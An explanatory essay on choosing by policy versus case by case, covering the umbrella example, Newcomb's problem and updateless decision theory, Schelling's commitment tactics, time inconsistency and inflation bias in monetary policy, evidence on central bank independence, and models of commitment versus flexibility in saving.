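# Deciding by Policy or Case by Case: Precommitment, Unforeseen Situations and Updateless Decision Theory

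## Acts, policies and when the two ways of choosing agree

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a machine. Much of the theory concerns which single act is best, given the agent's options and information. But an agent can also choose in advance by settling on a policy, a function that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. "Take the umbrella if rain is forecast, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. So is a regulator's published rule about which trial results will get a new drug approved.

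Act-level choice means waiting for the observation and then picking the act that looks best given everything known then. Policy-level choice means picking the policy that looks best before the observations arrive, and then doing what it prescribes. Economists call a judgement ex ante if it is made before the relevant information arrives, as in policy-level choice, and ex post if it is made after, as in act-level choice.

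The difference matters in practice because people do not always carry out the policies they announce. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes a drug regulator that rejects a drug after seeing the trial data, although the data meet every condition in its own public rule, and a researcher who promises one method of estimation in a pre-analysis plan but switches to another because the resulting estimate is too noisy. Both had kept their discretion, the freedom to choose the act when the occasion comes. The alternative is precommitment, a step taken now that fixes a later act or penalizes departing from it. Examples are a binding contract and a deposit that the agent forfeits by backing out. Precommitment has drawbacks, though, and is worthwhile only if the act that looks best on the day can differ from the one that the best policy prescribes, which is impossible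 in a large class of ordinary cases.

### A forecast and an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent prefers it. A walker who takes the umbrella stays dry but has to carry it, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

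Now let the walker read a forecast first. The prior, meaning the probabilities the agent holds before the observations in question, has to cover the forecast as well as the weather. Suppose it looks like this:

| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It stays dry | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Rain still has a total probability of 0.6. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or five in six. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of about 1.7, against 5 for taking it. After a forecast of dry weather, the probability of rain falls to 0.1 / 0.4, or one in four, and leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 7.5, against 5 for taking it. So an act-level chooser takes the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leaves it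 otherwise.

A policy-level chooser never updates. There are two forecasts and two acts, hence four policies, and the walker scores each of them under the prior:

| Policy | Part from days with a rain forecast | Part from days with a dry forecast | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Always leave it | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Follow the forecast | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defy the forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 |

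Following the forecast has the highest total, and it is also what the act-level chooser does. The middle columns show that taking the umbrella on a forecast of rain adds 3 to the total, whatever the walker would have done on a forecast of dry weather. Neither half of the policy affects the value of the other, so the walker can find the best policy by choosing each half separately.

### The agreement result

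The general argument has the same shape. Describe each state of the world, s, finely enough that it includes what the agent will observe in it, and write oₛ for that observation. Write P(s) for the prior probability of the state, π for a policy, and u(a, s) for the utility of doing act a in state s. The policy's expected utility is then

EU(π) = Σₛ P(s) × u(π(oₛ), s).

Next, we can group the states by what the agent observes in them. The group for observation o contributes the sum of P(s) × u(π(o), s) over its states. This sum depends only on π(o), the act the policy assigns to o, so each group's sum can be maximized separately, and doing so maximizes the total. Dividing a group's sum by the probability of its observation gives the expected utility of the act after updating, and doesn't change which act is best. An agent who picks the best act after each observation therefore carries out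 the best policy, even if it never thinks about policies.

The converse also holds. Lim (2026) states in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that a rule is best under the prior if and only if it picks the best act after almost every observation. "Almost every" means all except observations with prior probability zero. Those observations add nothing to expected utility whatever the agent does, so a best policy can prescribe any act for them.

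Lim points out that act-level choice is also much less work. With ten possible observations and two acts, choosing a policy means comparing 1,024 policies, while act-level choice means choosing between two acts ten times. An agent in a world where the result holds therefore has no reason to bind itself and should decide case by case.

Statisticians have nonetheless disagreed about which procedure is fundamental. Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory evaluates whole rules before any data come in. James Berger accepted that minimising expected loss in advance and minimising it after updating are mathematically equivalent, but according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he still held that the after-updating view is correct and Wald's "bizarre". The disagreement makes no practical difference as long as the two procedures give the same answers.

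The algebra assumes an agent with a single prior who maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning. Some statisticians instead use a set of priors and judge each option by its worst case across the set. For them the agreement generally fails, and Lim explains why by imagining an adversary who chooses the least favourable prior. The adversary must commit to one prior for all observations if the agent evaluates whole policies, but can pick a different prior for each observation if the agent evaluates acts after seeing the data. In the other direction, the economist Peter Hammond showed that only an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning can count on carrying out whichever plan looks best at the start of a sequence of choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* recounts. His proof assumes that the agent anticipates its own later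 choices and reasons backwards from them. Critics mostly reject that assumption or his notion of consistency.

### Four ways for the agreement to fail

Even for a fully Bayesian agent, the best policy and the best act can differ. The derivation showing that they agree requires four conditions. The agent's preferences must stay the same between planning and acting. The agent must face each choice only once, or at least be able to tell the occasions apart. The prior must already include every state that matters. The payoff in a state must depend only on that state and the act taken there, so the world cannot respond to the policy itself.

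*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a simple argument for choosing by policy when one of these conditions fails. Choosing after the observation is usually the best policy, it argues, but where the two methods differ the policy-level chooser does better, because it can always adopt the policy of acting as an act-level chooser would, while the act-level chooser cannot always act as a policy-level chooser would. This is mathematically correct, because any pattern of case-by-case choices is itself a policy and so cannot score higher than the best one. But the score is based on the agent's prior and original preferences, and how much it matters depends on which condition has failed.

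The two ways of choosing can disagree, first, when preferences change. Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but he foresees that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island forever. He would most like to sail past unbound, but he knows he would abandon that plan, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. In the formula, the u with which he ranks policies is not the u with which he would choose the act. The passage of time alone can have the same effect. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum where much of that theory was developed, describes someone for whom $100 in a week is as good as $200 in two weeks. If both dates are a year later, the same person much prefers to wait for the $200. This is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best now is no longer best by the agent's later preferences when the time comes to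 carry it out. The prior score favours the policy here, but the later self can fairly ask why the earlier self's preferences should be the ones that count.

The two ways of choosing can also disagree when an agent faces the same choice twice and cannot tell which occasion it is on. The absent-minded driver, for example, cannot distinguish one motorway exit from the next. The payoff depends on what the agent does on both occasions, and a policy settles both, whereas an act settles only one. Choosing an act also requires a probability that this is the earlier occasion, which a prior over states of the world does not by itself supply. A series of choices does not cause this problem if the agent remembers what it has seen, because it can then work backwards from the last choice.

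Conditioning can't handle states missing from the prior, because it only rescales probabilities the agent already has. A walker who has never conceived of a wind strong enough to wreck an umbrella has no term for it in the sum. If the walker later conceives of it (awareness growth), conditioning doesn't determine how likely it should now seem. This is the failure that creates a difficulty for Soares and Fallenstein's argument. The policy still has the best score under the prior, but the prior left out something that matters, so it is no longer obvious why anyone should defer to that score.

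The remaining case is a world that responds to the policy. If other people act on what they expect the agent to do, the agent's disposition on one occasion can alter what happens on another, or alter which states are likely. Governments face this whenever the public forms expectations about their future conduct, and learning software can face it too. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, normally assumes an environment that stays fixed whatever policy the program follows, but *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses environments in which the rewards depend directly on the policy. In such environments, a program that learns the values of single acts may never settle on the best policy. In the derivation, P(s) becomes P(s | π), the probability of the state given the policy, and the sum may no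 longer split into terms that the agent can maximise one by one.

### Newcomb's problem

The purest case of a world that responds to the agent's way of choosing is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast what the agent would do, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing or left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is reliable.

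| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either column, and it is the right choice under causal decision theory (CDT), where the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, so the probability of the million, x, is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth x × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever x is.

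Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on choosing it. It weights each outcome by P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, whereas CDT uses P(s). One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through an example in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. One-boxing then has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. In the umbrella example, CDT and EDT give the same answer because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it.

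One-boxing is also the better policy ex ante if the agent evaluates policies evidentially, as Cooper and colleagues do. For a causal theorist, the better policy depends on whether the agent can commit before the predictor studies it. An agent that can do so has a causal reason to bind itself to one-boxing, since the commitment will affect the forecast. But if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, CDT favours two-boxing from every standpoint the agent could occupy after being born, as Cooper and colleagues note.

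EDT agrees with the best policy here, but it is still an act-level theory, and it departs from the best policy when the puzzle changes slightly. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Once an agent has seen the million and updated on it, its choice gives it no further evidence about what the boxes contain, so EDT, like CDT, takes both. Yet before seeing the boxes, the agent would have wanted to commit to taking only one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that to act as it would have precommitted to act, an agent has to choose its decision rule instead of its act and also stop conditioning on what it has observed. If it chose a rule after updating on the million, it would still take both boxes.

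Many causal theorists accept that it is advantageous to be the sort of agent who one-boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the problem arises, even though the one-boxing it later produces is irrational.

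## How commitment changes what other people do

Rivals, lenders and voters predict one another's behavior every day and act on their predictions, as the imaginary predictor does in Newcomb's problem. Even if their predictions aren't very accurate, an agent's policy influences what they do before the agent acts, as long as the predictions depend at least partly on how the agent is disposed to choose. An agent that decides case by case ignores this influence because it is already in the past when the agent chooses.

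### Binding oneself against a rival

An extra option can hurt an agent in bargaining because the other side knows about it, whereas an agent can safely ignore an extra option when no one else's choices affect the outcome. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would go higher if pushed. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, so the buyer would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

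The game of Chicken has the same logic. Two drivers approach each other on a road wide enough for one, and each can yield or drive on. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row driver's payoff and the second is the column driver's.

| | Column yields | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Row drives on | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If neither can commit, there are three stable outcomes. In two of them, one driver drives on and the other yields. In the third, each drives on with probability one half, so they crash one time in four. If Row throws the steering wheel out of the window where Column can see it, Column gets 1 by yielding and 0 by driving on, so Column yields. Row gets 3 by giving up the option of yielding. If Row had kept the wheel and chosen case by case, Row would have yielded on seeing Column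 drive on. If Column knew this, Column would have driven on.

The tactic fails badly if both drivers use it, since a race to commit first can end in a crash. Schelling describes a milder version in which two people bargain by letter. Each signs a binding final offer before the other's arrives, and there is no sale.

A commitment can also be conditional. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) applies the same ordering of payoffs to two countries that dispute territory, with mobilising an army in place of driving on. If one country can bind itself to mobilise if and only if the other does, the other gets 0 from mobilising and 2 from refraining, so it refrains and both get 2. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain. If it has probability p, mobilising is worth 3 × (1 − p) to the other country, which is less than 2 whenever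 p is above one third.

Without the commitment, the first country would not retaliate, because war gives it 0 and backing down gives it 1. The threat works only if the country never has to carry it out. This is an uncomfortable example of the advantage of policies, because if deterrence fails, the policy requires the country to do something that harms everyone.

### Letting others rely on one's conduct

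Commitment can benefit both parties, not only the one who commits. Schelling points out that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because a firm that nobody can sue has trouble borrowing money or signing contracts. Suppose a loan of $100 would let a firm earn $150, out of which it could repay $120. Once it has the $150, a firm that chooses case by case and has no future dealings to protect does best to keep it all. The lender foresees this and refuses the loan, so both get nothing. If the lender can sue, the firm will repay, so the lender makes the loan and gains $20, and the firm gains $30 because it has lost the option of cheating.

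A policy that others know about can help people coordinate even when no one is tempted to cheat. In one of Schelling's experiments, two people each name a positive integer and win a prize if the numbers match. Neither player cares which number they settle on. Most people name 1 because it stands out, but if one player were known always to name 7, the other could name 7 too.

### Plans that are best until people have acted on them

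Schelling's bargainers want something from someone else. It is less obvious why a government that wants only what is best for the public would bind itself. Economists such as Milton Friedman had argued for fixed rules in monetary policy, but mainly because they doubted that central banks knew enough or could resist political pressure. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, recalls that until 1977 discretion seemed to dominate rules as a matter of logic, because a competent policymaker with discretion could follow the best rule and still be free to change course.

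This argument reverses the roles in Soares and Fallenstein's argument for policies. It fails if the public reacts to the policymaker's freedom itself. People who know the policymaker can depart from the rule, and will want to, behave differently than they would if the rule were binding.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* with a two-period model. In each period the government acts (g₁, then g₂) and the public makes decisions (x₁, then x₂). Everyone agrees on an objective, S, that depends on all four. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends on g₂ as well as g₁. For example, a firm deciding whether to build a factory this year cares about next year's taxes.

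A government that decides afresh in the second period takes x₁ as settled. It counts the direct effect of g₂ on S and the indirect effect through x₂, and it adjusts g₂ until the two sum to zero:

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) = 0.

Kydland and Prescott call the resulting plan consistent, meaning that each act is best when its time comes. A government that could fix g₂ at the outset would also count the effect on x₁, so its condition has an extra term:

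∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) + (∂x₁/∂g₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of g₂ on the public's earlier decisions, multiplied by how much a change in those decisions changes S. The two conditions agree only if this term is zero, either because the public doesn't respond to what it expects or because its response doesn't affect S. Otherwise the consistent plan is suboptimal.

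The best plan in this model is time-inconsistent because x₁ is already in the past by the second period, so g₂ can no longer influence it. Ulysses needed the mast because the sirens would change what he wanted, but this government isn't short-sighted, and its preferences, represented by S, stay the same throughout. Kydland and Prescott need to assume only that people have some idea of how policymakers will respond to changing conditions, not that they forecast perfectly.

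Their first example is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but once people have built, the government's best choice is to protect the houses with expensive dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It could have avoided the expense if people had believed that it would leave them unprotected. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) gives a similar example with disaster relief instead of dams. Officials announce that they won't help flood victims, then compensate them in full after the flood is shown on television, and people start building there again.

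The second example is patents. Once an invention exists, a patent only restricts its supply, so it looks best to cancel the patent and let everyone use the invention. Barro (1984) explains in *Rules versus Discretion* that a benevolent government with no commitments would void all the old patents once and for all while continuing to issue new ones. Inventors would then expect the new patents to be voided too, and would have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott remark that hardly anyone would take this proposal seriously. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of the monopoly, which is a question about policies. Kydland and Prescott complained that economists did not reason the same way about inflation.

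### The inflation game

Firms and unions set prices and wages according to the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, output rises and unemployment falls for a while. Even a benevolent government may value that, because taxes and other distortions can keep employment lower than people would want overall. The government also gains because surprise inflation reduces the real value of its debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put this gain at about $10 billion for each percentage point of surprise inflation in the United States in 1981. But inflation also does harm, and they assume that each additional point does more harm than the last.

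Write i for inflation and e for the inflation the public expects. The government's loss in each period is

(a/2) × i² − b × (i − e),

where a measures how much inflation hurts and b how much a surprise helps. Under discretion, the government takes e as given. Raising i slightly adds a × i to the cost of inflation and b to the benefit of surprise, so the government stops where a × i = b, which gives i = b/a. The public can work this out too, so e is also b/a. There is no surprise and no benefit, and the loss is b²/(2a).

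A government that can bind itself to a rule chooses i and e together, because the public will expect whatever the rule prescribes. The surprise term disappears, leaving a loss of (a/2) × i², so the best rule is zero inflation, with a loss of zero. But once people expect zero inflation, the government is tempted to break the rule. With e fixed at 0, the loss is again smallest at i = b/a, where it is b²/(2a) − b²/a = −b²/(2a). The temptation, or the gain from breaking the rule, is therefore b²/(2a).

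The table shows the loss in all four combinations. The figures in brackets are for a = 1 and b = 4, so that b/a is 4%.

| | Public expects zero | Public expects b/a |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation is zero | 0 (0) | b²/a (16) |
| Inflation is b/a | −b²/(2a) (−8) | b²/(2a) (8) |

The top right cell shows why a government with discretion can't just decide to behave well. If people expect 4% and get zero, the negative surprise causes a recession, which is the worst result in the table.

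This problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the public as the predictor. Whatever the public expects, inflating is better for the government by b²/(2a), just as two-boxing is better by $1,000. Yet a government that is expected to hold inflation at zero, and does so, ends up with a smaller loss than one that is expected to inflate. This case is easier for the causal theorist than one where the predictor works from DNA, because a government can often bind itself before the public forms its expectations.

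In Barro's account of the equilibrium, inflation under discretion rises until a further surprise would do as much harm as good. At that point the policymaker could still fool people but no longer wants to. The model therefore predicts that central bankers under discretion won't be trying to surprise the public, but that inflation will be high anyway. This answers the obvious objection that real central bankers don't spend their days planning surprises.

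That answers the objection as stated, but the answer depends entirely on the prediction of high inflation, and the evidence for that prediction is mixed. Fischer observed in 1988 that central banks with discretion had kept inflation low in Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Britain and the United States had even forced prices down after several major wars to return to their old gold parities. He concluded that the theory had to explain why the bias was worse in some countries than in others and how some had suppressed it. Barro and Gordon also admit that economists have no very convincing explanation of why steady inflation is costly, although the model depends on that cost.

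### What makes a commitment credible

One explanation for the low-inflation countries is that something other than a formal rule committed their central banks to keeping inflation low. A commitment changes other people's behaviour only if they believe the agent will keep it, and they have reason to believe that only if the agent would lose by breaking it.

Other people must also be able to see the commitment and check whether the agent keeps it. Schelling says that a commitment the other side cannot observe gives up flexibility needlessly. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and the announcement wasn't believed. Modern central banks avoid this problem by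 publishing a numerical inflation target and reporting on it regularly. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* argues that the publicity itself gives them more to lose by reneging.

A commitment must be hard to reverse, and reversal is often easier than it looks. In Schelling's house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Laws can also be easy to reverse. Barro notes that the Gold Standard Act did not protect people who held gold or gold contracts when the government changed course in 1933. Money and Banking makes the same point about laws against bank bailouts. In a crisis, legislators under enough pressure will repeal the ban, much as Congress created a rescue programme in October 2008. Its remedy is to require banks to hold more capital and to prepare for their orderly failure, so that refusing a bailout would no longer be a disaster. Refusing would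 then look like the best choice in a crisis, and less would depend on the promise not to bail banks out.

Delegation does something similar by giving the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling's example is a motorist who cannot credibly threaten to sue over a small accident but whose insurance company can, because it has to protect its reputation for future cases. In monetary policy, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker's weight on inflation is 4a instead of a, discretion produces inflation of b/(4a). With the figures above, inflation falls from 4% to 1%, and society's loss, measured by its own weight a, falls from 8 to 0.5. The banker has complete discretion and still comes close to the result of the rule. But this works only if the government can't overrule or replace the banker whenever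 it wants a boom.

Reputation can support a commitment without any institution if the situation repeats. Barro and Gordon suppose that the public trusts the government's announced rule if inflation matched expectations in the previous period. If it didn't, people expect inflation of b/a for one period and then trust the government again. A government that breaks a rule of zero inflation gains b²/(2a) now and loses the same amount next period. Because it discounts the future by a factor q that is less than 1, that loss counts as only q × b²/(2a) today. This is always less than the gain, so zero inflation isn't credible.

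A less ambitious rule can be. If the rule allows some inflation, cheating gains less, and the temptation shrinks faster than the punishment does. The two are equal at

i = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q),

which is the lowest inflation that reputation can support in this set-up. With b/a at 4% and q at 0.9 it comes to about 0.2%, but with q at 0.5 it is 1.3%. Impatient governments, or governments in the middle of a war, get results closer to discretion.

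Longer punishments support better rules. If a single breach destroyed trust for good, zero inflation would be credible under the loss function above for any q of at least one half. But nothing in the model determines how long the public's distrust will last. Barro writes of a "bootstrap character," meaning that many different patterns of belief would each give the policymaker a reason to confirm them, and it is unclear how an economy would arrive at the best one. Reputation can also fail if everyone knows when the game ends. The government would cheat in the last period regardless, so it has no reason to protect its reputation in the period before, and so on back to the first. Fischer describes models that avoid this by making the public unsure whether the government is the kind that would ever inflate. A government that would like to inflate then imitates one that never would, at least until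 the end is near.

Schelling suggested that people can turn a single exchange into a repeated one. Two parties may each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but both may be afraid to go first. If they split the sum into many small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment.

### Evidence from central banks

Many governments have taken the advice to delegate. Central bank independence, meaning that politicians do not influence monetary policy, has increased considerably in almost all countries since the 1990s, according to a survey by Sylvester Eijffinger and Jakob de Haan (IMFS, 2026). By one count cited in the survey, reforms after 2016 increased independence in 35 cases and reduced it in 7.

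Economists first tested whether central bank independence lowers inflation by scoring each country's central bank law for independence and comparing the scores with inflation rates. Studies from the early 1990s found that countries with more independent central banks had lower and often steadier inflation. This is weak evidence for a causal effect. A country's score seldom changes much, so the comparison is mostly between countries, and a public that detests inflation might produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. The scores are also unreliable. Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, find that different indices give some central banks strikingly different scores, even though most of the indices derive from a single original.

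Later work follows countries over time as their laws change. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports a European Central Bank study that concludes the relationship is causal. A reform of average size raised a central bank's credibility, measured by how close inflation comes to the official target, by 6% after ten years. The gain may be modest partly because legal independence doesn't guarantee independence in practice. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* cites a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, about 10% of which came under political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection. Governments may also respond to a reform by appointing a friendlier governor.

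*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) therefore looks at changes of governor instead of laws. It covers 132 changes at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024, and uses press reports to identify which were politically motivated. Long-term inflation expectations stood about one percentage point above target where most changes were political, and more than two points above where nearly all were. The legal indices showed no such relationship.

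They then compared what happened after political changes of governor with what happened elsewhere, controlling for earlier economic trends. After a political change was announced, short-term interest rates fell, inflation and expected inflation rose, and the economy grew faster. This closely resembles the cheating cell of the table and suggests that b is above zero and the temptation is real. Long-term expectations rose only when the new governor also held unorthodox views on monetary policy, by half a point to a full point within two years.

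This is better evidence than the older correlations, though classifying the cases took judgement, and a government that pushes out its governor may be changing its budget plans at the same time. Politicians who care less about inflation than the public does would also produce much the same results as the well-meaning policymakers in Barro and Gordon's model. The evidence therefore supports keeping monetary policy out of politicians' control, but it can't show that a benevolent government would need to bind itself too.

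## How much discretion a good commitment leaves

Barro and Gordon's best rule is zero inflation every year, because nothing in their model makes one year different from another. Most commitments have to cover more varied circumstances. A household that vows to save the same sum every month will regret the vow when the roof leaks, and a government that has forbidden itself to borrow will regret it after an earthquake.

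In principle, a policy can allow for leaks and earthquakes. If an outsider can verify that the roof is leaking, a contract can include that exception, and the household loses nothing by binding itself. But sometimes only the agent can see how great the need is, and it sees this just when temptation gives it a reason to exaggerate. The commitment then has to leave the agent some choice. Economic models of this trade-off between commitment and flexibility assume that the agent can list every possible need in advance and say how likely each one is, so they don't cover needs that nobody has thought of.

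### Present bias

A saver's preferences can change merely because a date arrives, depending on how the saver discounts the future. Economists usually assume that each period of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by a constant factor, δ. If δ is 0.9 a year, a benefit next year is worth 0.9 times as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit in two years is worth 0.81 times as much. The relative weight of two future dates stays the same as they approach, so a plan that looks best in January still looks best in June. The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that other patterns of discounting lack this property. People who discount in some other way without noticing it keep abandoning their plans and become spendthrifts. If they notice, they may restrict their own future behaviour, even if they have to give something up to do so.

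Present bias is an extra weight on whatever happens now. In the beta-delta model, the usual way to represent it, utility as judged today is

u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

where u₀ is today's utility, u₁ is the next period's, and so on. If β is 1, this is ordinary discounting. If β is below 1, everything that isn't immediate shrinks by the same proportion.

Suppose a worker will receive $1,000 in June and divide it between spending in June and savings for December. For simplicity, let δ be 1, let savings earn no interest, and let the utility of each sum be its logarithm, so the worker divides the money in proportion to the weights on the two months. In January both months lie in the future, so β multiplies both and cancels out, and the best plan is $500 for each. When June comes, its weight is 1 and December's is β. If β is two thirds, the worker spends $600 and saves $400.

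Economists usually judge the result by the worker's preferences in January, because the worker would favour the even split on every date before the money arrives. This convention doesn't prove that the worker is mistaken in June. If we accept it and the worker's needs are known in advance, the remedy is to lock away $500 in January. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) point out in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* that models of temptation had generally led to this extreme answer of removing every later choice.

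### A cap in a small model

Uncertainty changes the answer, as a model in which each act is a number can show. The right act, t, depends on circumstances and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The later self observes t but is biased upwards and would pick t + b. The earlier self knows the bias, b, but not t, and can only restrict what the later self may pick. The loss is the square of the distance between the chosen act and t.

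Full discretion produces a loss of b² every time. A fixed act removes the bias but ignores the circumstances. The best fixed act is 0.5, and its average loss, the average squared distance between it and t, is 1/12, or about 0.083. If b is 0.2, the loss from full discretion is 0.040, so an earlier self that had to choose between these two extremes should choose full discretion despite the bias.

A cap is better than either. Suppose the later self may pick anything up to 0.8. When t is below 0.6, the cap makes no difference. The later self picks t + 0.2, and the loss is 0.04 as before. When t is above 0.6, the later self wants more than 0.8 and has to settle for 0.8. The error is then at most 0.2 in either direction, and its square averages about 0.013. The expected loss is

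0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.013 ≈ 0.029.

This cap never does worse than full discretion, whatever t turns out to be. It removes only the choices at the top of the range, where the later self most clearly overshoots. If the later self wants 1.1, for example, that choice can't be right, because t never exceeds 1.

For a general cap c that leaves the later self some freedom, the expected loss is

(c − b) × b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

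This is smallest at c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − (4/3)b³. The best cap also equals the average of the right acts in the cases where it binds. When b is 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, and it binds for values of t between 0.6 and 1, which average 0.8.

| Bias b | Full discretion | Fixed act of 0.5 | Cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
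| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Discretion beats the fixed act when b is below about 0.29. The cap beats both until b reaches 0.5, where the best cap is also 0.5 and always binds, so it is equivalent to the fixed act.

The spread of t matters as much as the bias. If t ranges from 0 to 2 and b is still 0.2, the loss is 0.040 under discretion, 0.333 under the best fixed act and 0.035 under the best cap, so the cap is only slightly better than full discretion. If t ranges only from 0 to 0.4, the best cap leaves no discretion and the loss is 0.013. An agent should therefore leave itself more discretion when its circumstances vary more relative to its bias.

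Forbidding a band of acts in the middle, so that the later self must choose something clearly low or clearly high, does harm when t is uniform. A later self that wanted an act inside the band would move to the nearer edge. Half of these moves are downwards and reduce the overshooting, and half are upwards and add to it. The average overshoot stays at b, but individual overshoots vary more, and a band of width d adds d²/12 to the average loss on those occasions. If low values of t were much more common than high ones within the band, most of the moves would be downwards and the band could be worth having.

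The economist Bengt Holmström studied limits of this kind in the 1970s and called them interval controls. *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World* (Galperti, 2015) quotes his observation that they are widely used in practice and need little information or monitoring to enforce.

### Saving at least a minimum

Amador, Werning and Angeletos apply the same reasoning to saving. A taste shock, θ, multiplies the worker's utility from spending in June. A high θ means an urgent need, and only the June self can observe θ. In the $1,000 example, the January self wants to spend θ/(θ + 1) of the money in June, but the June self spends θ/(θ + β). Here θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is still two thirds.

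| Need θ | Spending the January self wants | Spending with full discretion | Spending with the best minimum on savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $333 | $429 | $429 |
| 0.75 | $429 | $529 | $529 |
| 1 | $500 | $600 | $529 |
| 1.5 | $600 | $692 | $529 |

With a need of 1, the June self spends $600, which is what the January self would want for a need of 1.5. In general, a June self with need θ spends what the January self would want for a need of θ/β. As long as the worker might really have a need of θ/β, the January self can't dismiss the June choice as temptation. But when θ is above 1, the June self wants to spend more than $600, which no possible need would justify. There is no point in letting spending rise with θ in that range, so it should be the same for every need above 1.

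Amador and colleagues prove that the best limit is stricter still. In this example, the worker should have to save at least $471, which limits spending to $529. The limit binds whenever the need θ is above 0.75, which happens three times in four. Needs above 0.75 average 1.125, for which the January self would choose to spend $529, so the limit is right on average for the occasions when it binds, as in the cap model. The drawback is that a worker with a need of 1.5 has to spend $71 less than even the January self would have wanted.

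Stronger temptation requires a higher minimum. With β at 0.8, the minimum is $444 and binds half the time. With β at 0.5, it is $500 and always binds, so the worker has no discretion.

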